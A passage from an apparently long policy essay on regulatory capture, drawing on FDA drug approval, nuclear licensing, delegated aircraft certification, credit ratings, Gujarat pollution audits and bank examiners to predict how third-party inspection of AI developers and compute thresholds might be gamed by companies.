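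Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that Biogen had steered the FDA away from its legal duty, and the investigation found some. But patients' groups had also campaigned hard for the drug, and the FDA had approved no new type of Alzheimer's treatment since 2003, so Carpenter's model would also have predicted a generous decision. Whatever the FDA's reasons, the approval did Biogen little good, because Medicare refused to pay for Aduhelm outside clinical trials and few doctors prescribed it. Biogen gave it up in 2024.

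### One standard for every disease

Whether the FDA is too strict may depend on the disease. In a conventional trial, a useless drug has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing the test for effectiveness. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated what chance would do patients the least harm overall, given how much each disease shortens or worsens their lives. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, it was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, so the usual standard was far too strict. For prostate cancer, which many men live with for years, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, so the usual standard was somewhat too lax.

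The FDA does not apply the 2.5 percent standard uniformly. It traditionally wanted two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass both only about once in 1,600 attempts. For many cancers and rare diseases, it has long accepted one trial, or a change in a laboratory measurement that may predict a benefit. Isakov and her colleagues also assumed that companies would behave the same way whatever the standard. If the FDA approved a quarter of the useless drugs for a disease, companies would have less reason to drop weak candidates early, and doctors would have less reason to trust an approval.

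Carpenter's theory offers a political reason why some patients get a more generous standard than others. People with AIDS or multiple sclerosis, and parents of children with slow genetic diseases, have years to organise. Most people with pancreatic cancer die within a year of diagnosis, so few survive to campaign. The patients whom strict rules harm most may therefore find it hard to oppose them.

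### Political pressure since 2020

In the autumn of 2020, White House officials wanted a Covid vaccine quickly and resisted the FDA's plan to require two months of safety data. The agency published the requirement anyway. Nine vaccine makers had already promised not to seek approval until large trials showed their vaccines were safe and effective, because public distrust would have hurt them all. The FDA authorised the first vaccine in December, far faster than usual. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan, who had worked in the Trump White House, estimated that this speed had unprecedented net benefits. The FDA's reputation gave companies a reason to support a demanding regulator and gave its officials some protection from politicians.

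That protection looked weaker in 2025. In July, after patients died of liver failure, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that mainly affects boys. Families objected, and a prominent activist close to President Trump attacked Vinay Prasad, the official in charge. Within two weeks the FDA let shipments resume for boys who could still walk, and Prasad left the agency, though he returned less than two weeks later.

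The FDA also began to issue priority vouchers, which offer a decision within one or two months instead of ten to twelve, for drugs that its leaders thought served national priorities. One of the criteria was a lower price. In November 2025 Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received vouchers for obesity drugs on the day they announced price agreements with the president. A voucher does not change the evidence a drug needs, and a government can reasonably want cheaper medicine. But awarding vouchers this way ties the speed of a safety review to a company's deal with the White House, much as one would expect where politicians control the agency.

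In February 2026 political control of the FDA led it to refuse even to review Moderna's new flu vaccine. Prasad signed the refusal letter because the company had compared the vaccine with a standard one that he considered inadequate for older people. About a week later, after public criticism, the agency agreed to review a revised application. The same month its leaders announced that one main trial, with supporting evidence, would normally be enough to approve a new drug. The agency was making approval easier in general but harder for a technology its leaders distrusted, so it is hard to describe as either captured by industry or simply cautious.

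Reputation theory assumes that officials expect to live with the results of their decisions. At least five people ran the FDA's drug centre in 2025, and few can have expected to still be there when a new drug's side effects became known.

From July 2025 the FDA published hundreds of letters explaining to companies why it would not approve their products, which made its refusals easier to check. Companies had usually kept these letters secret. A 2015 study by FDA researchers compared 61 of them with what the companies told the public. It found that companies issued no press release after 18 percent of the refusals, and that after another 21 percent they issued one that mentioned none of the agency's reasons. Publishing the letters makes it harder for a rejected company to claim that the FDA was unreasonable, so officials have less to fear from a justified refusal.

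### Which prediction fits?

Entry-barrier capture explains the least. Large companies have had advantages at the FDA, but a scandal produced the law that made testing so expensive, and small companies now discover more than half of the new drugs the agency approves. Many sell or license those drugs to a large company before the final trials, partly because it has the money and experience to get them through, so incumbents do gain something from the difficulty of approval. Clearer evidence of capture would be a rule that large companies sought and that kept out small companies' drugs without making patients safer.

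Fear of wrongful approval fits the years after 1962 well, but it cannot explain Aduhelm or the speed of the 1990s. Corrosive capture fits parts of the Aduhelm case. It fits the fee system less well, since companies paid for more reviewers as well as for deadlines, and patients benefited. The prediction that best fits the whole period is that the FDA responds to whoever can punish it for a decision. After thalidomide that was Congress and the press, from the late 1980s it was increasingly patients' groups, and in 2025 it was often the White House. This explanation would be doubtful if diseases with strong patients' groups got no faster or more generous decisions than equally deadly diseases without them.

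An AI regulator would have no close equivalent of the patients. Someone waiting for a new model usually has an older one to use, and few people could say that a delay was killing them. The pressure to approve new models would come mainly from developers, their investors and politicians worried about foreign competition.

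## Whom did nuclear licensing serve?

Among licensed industries, nuclear power carries the risks most like those people fear from AI. Severe accidents are rare, experts disagree about how rare, and the worst could hurt people who never bought electricity from the plant. Critics said that American reactor licensing favored the industry until the early 1970s and then stifled it for decades.

### The agency that promoted what it policed

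In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to make nuclear weapons, promote commercial reactors and protect the public from the reactors' hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010) wrote in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that politicians worried less about electricity supplies than about falling behind the Soviet Union. Both were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's safety work. Many utilities hesitated because reactors cost more than coal plants and nobody could rule out a disaster.

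In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's outside experts warned that too little was known to show it would be safe there. While the AEC was still considering the permit, its chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and in August it approved construction by three votes to one. A commissioner in the majority said that waiting for better evidence "might delay a very important program". Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

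Congress responded in 1957 by requiring public hearings and publication of the experts' reports. The same law, the Price-Anderson Act, added $500 million of government cover for each accident to the $60 million that private insurers offered. General Electric had threatened to stop work on a reactor unless the government provided this cover.

The AEC still tried to hide bad news. In 1970 and 1971 its researchers tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long, and about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the simulated leak. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. The AEC tried to keep the result secret, even from its oversight committee in Congress, while it drafted new rules. When the result became public, the AEC lost much of its credibility.

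The Price-Anderson Act looks like the kind of favour that Stigler expected industries to demand. The rest of the AEC's leniency fits Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture less well, because the industry hardly needed to steer an agency that Congress had ordered to promote reactors. The AEC was keener on reactors than many utilities were, and its committee in Congress kept complaining that it moved too slowly. The AEC also sometimes defied the industry, as in 1971, when it proposed to cut the permitted release of radioactive material from plants by a factor of about 100.

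According to the NRC's own account, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that one agency should not both promote and regulate the industry, though supporters hoped for faster licences and critics for stricter ones. Congress abolished the AEC, and the NRC opened in January 1975 with responsibility for safety alone.

Devanney, in *Conflict of Interest?*, defends the old arrangement on the grounds that the AEC's plants produced very cheap electricity and harmed no member of the public. But the safety record is weak evidence, because by 1974 American commercial reactors had run for only a few hundred years combined. Even if each reactor had a one in 1,000 chance of a severe accident every year, which would be alarmingly high, the chance of no severe accident in 300 years of combined operation would be about three in four.

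### Big donors and fewer inspections

The NRC had no duty to promote reactors, but companies could still influence how it enforced its rules. In *Flexing Muscle*, Gordon and Hafer (2005) compared the NRC's inspection data for 63 privately operated plants with the political spending of their parent companies. Companies that spent more complied less, and the NRC monitored them less.

In Gordon and Hafer's model, a company spends money on politics to show the agency that it is willing to fight. Suppose that an inspection costs the agency $20,000, that half of plants have a violation, and that fixing one is worth $100,000 to the agency. An inspection then gains the agency $30,000 on average. If a company would get its allies in Congress to contest half the violations, and each fight would cost the agency $200,000 in time and goodwill, an inspection loses $20,000 on average. Any company can say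 that it would fight, but one that has already spent heavily on politics is easier to believe. The agency therefore doesn't inspect that company, which then has less reason to obey the rules.

The model also predicts that companies with publicly visible problems will spend less on politics, presumably because the agency has to inspect them anyway. The data gave this only qualified support. The main result is a correlation among 63 plants, and large donors may differ from small ones in other ways. But an agency concentrating on its worst plants would have inspected less compliant companies more. The result is some of the better statistical evidence of corrosive capture at a safety regulator.

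The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how risky such leniency could be. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year so that its owner could look for cracks, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. According to ProPublica, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner's finances. The NRC's chairman disputed this and said that the agency had adequate technical grounds for its decision.

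Owners' incentives may matter as much as inspections. Around 2000, utilities with state-controlled prices sold about half of American reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these plants with changes at the others and found that safety improved after the sales. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), she attributed the improvement to safety incidents costing the new owners more. At $40 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that shuts down loses almost $1 million of sales a day.

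Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in such research and found much smaller and less significant effects. Hausman answered their criticisms in a *Comment* (2019). The more cautious conclusion is that ending price control did not make the plants more dangerous. The emergency shutdowns that Lei and Tsai counted are an imperfect measure of safety, because an owner who loses money from every shutdown might keep running a plant that ought to stop. A company also has less reason to prevent a catastrophe if the cost would exceed its assets or legal liability.

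### Why did utilities stop ordering reactors?

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and none for decades after 1978. They eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. Many supporters of nuclear power blame the regulators.

Licensing became slower. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a court ruled that the AEC itself had to study the environmental effects of reactors. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, found that construction permits took an average of 14 months before the ruling and 33 months for applications filed after it. Opponents' legal tactics explain only part of the delay. The economist Linda Cohen found that officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections at public hearings, although objections about accidents were associated with an extra 11 months. She blamed the delays mainly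 on the staff's own doubts about safety. In her thesis, Cohen (1979) traced the problem to the commissions' inability to decide how much risk was acceptable.

Slower reviews may have made reactors somewhat safer. Benson found that reactors whose operating licences took 10 percent longer later had about 4 percent fewer reported incidents, after allowing for their age and technology. The incidents were minor, and he did not claim to have proved that longer reviews prevented them.

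The timing of the collapse in orders suggests that demand mattered more than licensing. Orders kept rising for two years after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and fell once the 1973 oil crisis had slowed the growth of electricity use, before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, which doubles it in about ten years. Afterwards it grew by roughly 3 percent a year, or 34 percent in ten years, so a utility planning a decade ahead needed only about a third as much new capacity. Utilities also dropped plans for many coal plants, which needed no licence from the NRC.

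Regulation probably did more to raise costs. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) cites research showing that reactors under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and finished later cost 2.8 times as much, before interest, as those finished before it. New safety rules sometimes forced builders to tear out completed work. The cost comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of regulation, because projects already in trouble were more likely to be unfinished in 1979.

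*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) found that 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. Pielke links this largely to changing regulations, but poor management also contributed. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite interviews suggesting that workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashing schedules.

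They also studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor. They attributed about 30 percent of the rise in its cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety checks that interfered with construction. Regulation probably accounts for a larger share in total, since safety also influenced the design. But the building made up only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in the 1970s and 1980s, so the figure may not apply to the rest of the plant.

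Construction delays and high interest rates each increased the cost added by the other. A utility that borrows $2 billion in equal yearly instalments to build a reactor over five years, at 6 percent interest, owes about $2.25 billion at the end. Doubling the construction time adds $0.4 billion and doubling the interest rate adds $0.3 billion, but doubling both adds almost $1.3 billion. Nearly half of that increase arises only when both double, so no calculation can neatly divide the blame between regulators and lenders.

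Other countries had safety regulators too, and some controlled construction costs better. South Korea built a standard design repeatedly, and its costs per unit of capacity fell by about half between reactors begun in 1972 and those begun in 1997. This suggests that changing rules during construction raises costs more than keeping strict rules in place. But low costs do not prove that regulation is good. In 2012 South Korea discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts.

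### A barrier that hurt the incumbents

If incumbents capture a regulator to keep out competitors, they should get richer, as the owners of trucking permits did. But General Electric and Westinghouse, the leading reactor makers, lost almost all their new American orders. Most utilities were local monopolies with no rivals to keep out, and they had to write off billions of dollars on unfinished plants. The AEC also applied its new cooling standards to reactors that already had licences, whereas a rule meant to protect incumbents would normally have exempted existing reactors.

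The campaign for stricter licensing came mainly from environmentalists, consumer groups and state politicians, although coal producers gained from the decline of nuclear power and Stigler expected industries to seek help against substitutes. The campaign resembled what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. A *Book Review* of Wellock's later history, *Safe Enough?*, adds that early mistakes by regulators and the industry fed public mistrust, which led to excessive and chaotic regulation, so on this view the AEC's earlier leniency was partly responsible for it.

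The rules may still favour incumbents, even if no incumbent lobbied for this. The NRC developed them around large water-cooled reactors, so a start-up with another design has more to explain, as the first maker of a new medical device does.

### From caution to haste

By the 2020s both parties in Congress wanted more reactors. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. It also set a 25-month deadline for deciding some applications at existing sites and gave the agency more freedom over hiring and pay.

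President Trump's executive order of May 2025 went further, requiring decisions on new reactors within 18 months and on extending the life of old ones within 12. It also directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with White House review, and to cut its outside safety committee to the legal minimum. The AEC had overridden a warning from that committee in 1956. The administration wanted to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, and Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) noted that AI data centres were adding to the demand for power.

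In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner, before his term ended. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission makes such dismissals harder to challenge. Acharya (2026) reported in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, defended the agency's autonomy but said that growing power needs required faster licensing. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, argued that a regulator is no longer independent if the White House is involved in its process. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, quoted her and a joint warning from three former chairs that recent changes weakened protection for people near reactors.

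Decisions did become faster. NRC staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the planned 27, and the commission authorised its construction in March 2026. A quick review can still be careful, since the NRC had often been slow for no good reason. But when Congress gave the FDA deadlines in 1992, it also provided money for more reviewers, whereas the NRC had lost a net 500 or so staff in two years, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors. The agency had used its new powers over hiring and pay only to give 18 employees bonuses totalling $335,000.

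The NRC was also changing its rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page proposal on licensing, and Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reported another in September. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants rely on analyses and test data from reactor programmes run by the Energy Department and the military. The data may be good, but some of the evidence for licences now comes from a department that also promotes nuclear power.

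None of this yet shows that the NRC has approved an unsafe reactor. If haste is causing wrongful approvals, the first signs would probably be written objections from reviewers, repeated exemptions, or faults that inspectors find during construction. A serious accident might not happen for decades, even if the standard for approval were much too low.

### What to look for in AI

The AEC did worst when the evidence was unclear and a bad result would have embarrassed its programme. Japan kept a similar arrangement for much longer, and its nuclear safety agency still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power when the Fukushima plant failed in 2011. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the plant's operator had captured its regulators. An AI regulator inside a department that promotes the industry, as CAISI is, should therefore be slowest to publish bad results when they would disrupt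 a government plan. Prompt publication in such cases would count against this prediction. A separate agency would be safer, but the NRC's recent history suggests that a president can bring promotion back without merging agencies.

Nuclear regulators also became stricter or more lenient for reasons other than new evidence about danger. Accidents and public distrust made them cautious, while demand for electricity and rivalry with the Soviet Union, and later China, pushed them to hurry. AI regulation could swing similarly, and developers might face new duties halfway through a project, as reactor builders did after Three Mile Island. A regulator that kept its standards steady through both a frightening accident and a race with a foreign rival would be strong evidence against this prediction.

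## What happens when firms pay, choose or later hire their inspectors?

Governments often lack the staff or expertise to inspect an industry, so they rely on private inspectors or the companies' own employees. Many proposals for AI would do the same. Public choice theory predicts that inspectors will be lenient with whoever can end their income, which in these arrangements is usually the firm they inspect.

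### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

For more than 50 years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. They check designs against federal rules, and the manufacturer pays their salaries. They know the aircraft better than most officials could. Other countries have similar schemes. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, and they reported to its engineers. Under a programme the agency created in 2005, large manufacturers select and manage them.

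Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture.

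The investigators found four instances in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to represent the agency's interests. In 2013 one of these employees agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, because calling it a "new function" might have meant more certification work and pilot training. Four of these employees knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic, and the investigators found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 another employee asked within Boeing, but not at the FAA, whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, as it later did in both crashes. Some of this broke no rule, because nothing required these employees to pass such information on.

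In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own engineers on other safety questions, including lightning protection on the 787.

Capture explains only part of the failure. The FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had just made the software more powerful, so concealment was partly to blame. The FAA also had its own reason to delegate, because it was short of staff. Manufacturers lobbied for a law that widened delegation, but Congress passed it in October 2018, after the FAA had certified the MAX. American airlines had an excellent safety record during the years of delegation, so the MAX is poor evidence that delegated inspection usually fails. In this case, it failed on a system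 that Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play down.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS, gave the FAA a say over which of their employees act on its behalf, and set penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish these employees through pay and layoff rankings. The FAA took over the final safety approval of each new MAX in 2019, and let Boeing resume some of these approvals in September 2025. It also renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years from June 2025. The reforms gave the inspectors more protection and the FAA more information, but Boeing still paid the inspectors.

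### Ratings that borrowers pay for

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the main agencies began to charge the companies that issued bonds instead. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began officially recognising certain agencies, and regulators increasingly used their ratings to decide which bonds banks and funds could hold. An issuer then needed a high rating from a recognised agency even if investors doubted the rating, and could give its business to whichever agency was most generous.

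In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and 83 percent of them later lost it, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Bad forecasts of house prices explain some of these mistakes. The early 1970s provide a cleaner test of whether charging issuers raises ratings, because Moody's began doing so in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in 2012 that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did between those dates, and that the difference disappeared once both agencies charged issuers.

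*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a similar comparison by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, of one rating agency paid by issuers and another paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of a company differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

Making investors pay for ratings would not fully solve the problem. A fund that may buy only highly rated bonds can also want generous ratings, because they let it buy riskier bonds that pay more interest. The Dodd-Frank law of 2010 required regulators to rely less on ratings. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to issuers of complex securities, but the final law required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC did not create the board.

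### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and other economists worked with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to test assigning inspectors to plants. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reports, and none could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 for an audit, while honest measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

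A simple calculation shows why the threat of losing a certificate might not work. Suppose that an audit team has n clients, each worth the same profit. If it truthfully reports a violation, that client leaves and the team keeps n − 1. If it lies, it keeps all n unless the regulator finds out, with probability q, and closes it down. Lying is more profitable when

n(1 − q) > n − 1, which means q < 1/n

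Gujarat allowed each team to audit up to 15 plants, so a team with 15 would profit from lying if the regulator had less than about a 7 percent chance of catching it. The real chance was probably lower than that, because officials distrusted the audits and hardly read them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

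- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

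Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. Auditors had reported soot and dust from boilers at between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit for 73 percent of these plants. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85 percent of readings as legal when only 56 percent were, so they falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal.

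The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result. The firms responded to different incentives. They still weren't perfectly honest, as readings bunched somewhat below the limit.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28 percent. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations, because an honest report was most likely to bring severe penalties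 for the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The pollution result is less certain than the honesty result. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

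The experiment also cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Auditors' reported readings jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But accuracy bonuses require re-checks, and re-checks alone would leave auditors competing to please clients. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They warned that over time the colleges might start to collude with the auditors.

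Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state in 2015, so neither officials nor auditors could influence the choice. India followed with national rules in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reported that these rules assign auditors at random and exclude anyone with family or financial links to a project. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argued that auditors' fees should come from a central pool, and Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objected to unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency.

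### Two examiners for the same bank

Public inspectors can differ too, even when they apply identical rules. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, on a schedule set by law. Because the schedule does not depend on a bank's condition, researchers can compare how the two rate the same bank. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the government aid they received.

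State supervisors have a motive to be lenient, because they are funded largely by fees from the banks they supervise, and a bank can switch to a national charter. Yet the 2014 article found no evidence that self-interest, including the hope of a job in banking, explained their leniency. It pointed to the greater weight that state officials gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. An earlier draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), had named capture by the industry as part of the explanation, so the cause of the gap is less certain than its existence.

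State regulators disputed some of the data. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, they also complained that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the supervisors compared. The Federal Reserve did have a stake in the result, but the failures in lenient states would be hard to explain if federal examiners were simply too harsh.

An official who worries about a town's main lender may be sincere, but she may also be serving the politicians above her, who would have to answer for the lost jobs. Either way, the public elsewhere bears part of the cost when the bank fails.

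### Does the next job make inspectors softer?

The revolving door gives a firm influence over an inspector it does not yet pay. Many examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office leave to join law firms that apply for patents. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported in 2018 that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms they might have joined, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Later patents cited the extra patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality. If firms simply hired examiners who already liked their work, that would not explain why those examiners were also lenient towards firms that never hired them.

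Ed deHaan and three co-authors found nearly the opposite at the SEC. They followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who left for firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally enforced the law more aggressively than their colleagues, probably because defence firms want skilled litigators and winning hard cases is the best way to demonstrate that skill. However, there was some evidence of leniency among lawyers in the Washington office.

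The two results are compatible if inspectors try to show whatever their future employers value. A firm that files patent applications gains directly when an examiner grants them, and the examiner can do this quietly, one file at a time. A government lawyer in a public case shows more skill by winning than by giving way. A ban on taking industry jobs would remove both incentives, but it might also drive away good applicants.

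AI testers who hope to work for a developer could have an incentive to be either strict or lenient. A developer that wants to find its model's flaws may hire the tester who found the most, while one that wants a quick release may prefer a tester who was easy to work with. As in Leaver's model, leniency is more likely where outsiders cannot see the quality of a tester's work. The patent evidence would be a poor guide to AI testing if testers who later joined AI companies had reported as many serious flaws in private tests as those who did not.

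### Who would inspect AI developers?

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Governments would set the outcomes, and the regulators would compete to find the best ways of achieving them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which could be one of the regulators' customers. Ball's scheme would be voluntary. Developers that met a private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by their customers' misuse.

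The draft Great American AI Act would rely on licensed auditors. Some people want a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Brokers who deal with the public must join it and pay its fees. Some developers already use the simplest arrangement, inviting an outside group to test their model.

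| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who chooses the inspector? | Who checks the inspector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | The developer | The developer, among licensed regulators | The government, by results |
| Private governance (Ball) | Most likely the developer | The developer, which can also stay out | The government, which authorises each body |
| Licensed auditors | The developer, unless the law creates a common fund | The developer, unless the law assigns auditors | The licensing authority |
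| A body like FINRA | All members, through compulsory fees | No single developer, since one body covers everyone | A government agency |
| Invited evaluators | The developer, donors or the evaluator itself | The developer | Usually only readers of the published results |

The Gujarat auditors had licences too, so a licence alone offers little protection. AI evaluators may face more pressure to lie because there are few frontier developers. In the calculation above, a team with 15 clients profits from lying if its chance of exposure is below 7 percent, while an evaluator with four equally valuable clients profits if the chance is below 25 percent. Evaluators with strong principles or a reputation to protect will often be honest anyway, but clients who can choose their evaluator will tend to avoid them if an honest report would cost them money.

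Private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's market would face this pressure unless government audits were good enough to catch the lenient ones. Governments could judge the regulators by outcomes for frequent harms, such as fraudulent payments that a bank's AI system approves. For catastrophes, a clean record would prove as little as it did for early nuclear power. Officials would then have to examine the regulators' tests, but Hadfield and Clark proposed private regulators partly because governments lack the expertise to do that.

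Ball's paper includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among private bodies. Under one of them, all of a body's clients would lose legal protection if the government found the body negligent. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid the laxest bodies. The threat would be less convincing if a body's clients included most of the industry, since politicians might not dare to carry it out.

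With a single body like FINRA, firms would be unable to shop for a lenient inspector. Drug companies similarly pay for FDA reviews but cannot take an application to a rival agency. Members could still jointly influence the body to weaken its standards or, as North Carolina's dentists did, to exclude cheaper competitors. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, which gives some protection if the public members have independent expertise.

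Some invited evaluators avoid depending on fees. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has said it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. A developer still decides whom to invite, what they may see and how long they have. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result could lose its access, which may matter more to it than money.

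AI regulators could fairly easily copy Gujarat's random assignment and common fund. With only a few competent evaluators, assignments might need to last more than a year so that each evaluator had time to learn a developer's systems. Honest audits in Gujarat cost nearly twice the market price. A similar increase could burden small AI companies, but the fund could charge companies according to their revenue.

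AI evaluations would be harder to re-check than emissions in Gujarat, where the colleges could sample the same chimney with the same equipment. Two good evaluators may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a second team would need access to the same version of the model and enough time to test it. Paying evaluators for accuracy makes sense only for tests with a reasonably clear answer, such as whether a model completes a specified hacking task. The plants in Gujarat cleaned up only where they had reason to fear punishment, so honest reports on AI models would change little if nobody could fine a developer or block its model.

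If developers choose their evaluators, public choice theory predicts that results will cluster just below the level of danger that triggers extra duties. Clustering alone would be weak evidence of lenient evaluation, because developers might deliberately build models that stay below that level. A regulator could test for leniency by assigning a second evaluator to a random sample of models. If these evaluators found dangerous abilities no more often than the developers' chosen evaluators did, the prediction would be wrong.

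## Who gains and who escapes when rules start at a compute threshold?

A compute threshold determines which developers are subject to inspection, so companies have as much reason to fight over where it is set as over the duties that apply above it.

### What a threshold should do, in theory

Politicians gain by exempting small firms. Stigler noticed with oil refiners that small companies have more votes and sympathy than their sales would suggest. A rule that exempts them also often still covers most of the harm that worried its supporters. Public choice theory therefore predicts that an exemption will remove small firms' opposition, leaving a few large companies to argue about the duties.

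The exemption also creates a sudden cost for any company that outgrows it. Suppose the duties start at $500 million in revenue and cost every covered company $10 million a year. A company at the line pays 2 percent of its revenue, one with $30 billion pays about 0.03 percent, and one just below the line pays nothing. If a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it has to reach $550 million to be as well off as it was just under $500 million. Companies should therefore cluster just below the line, leaving a gap above it. The largest companies gain if the line keeps a rival small, as they do from other rules that raise rivals' costs.

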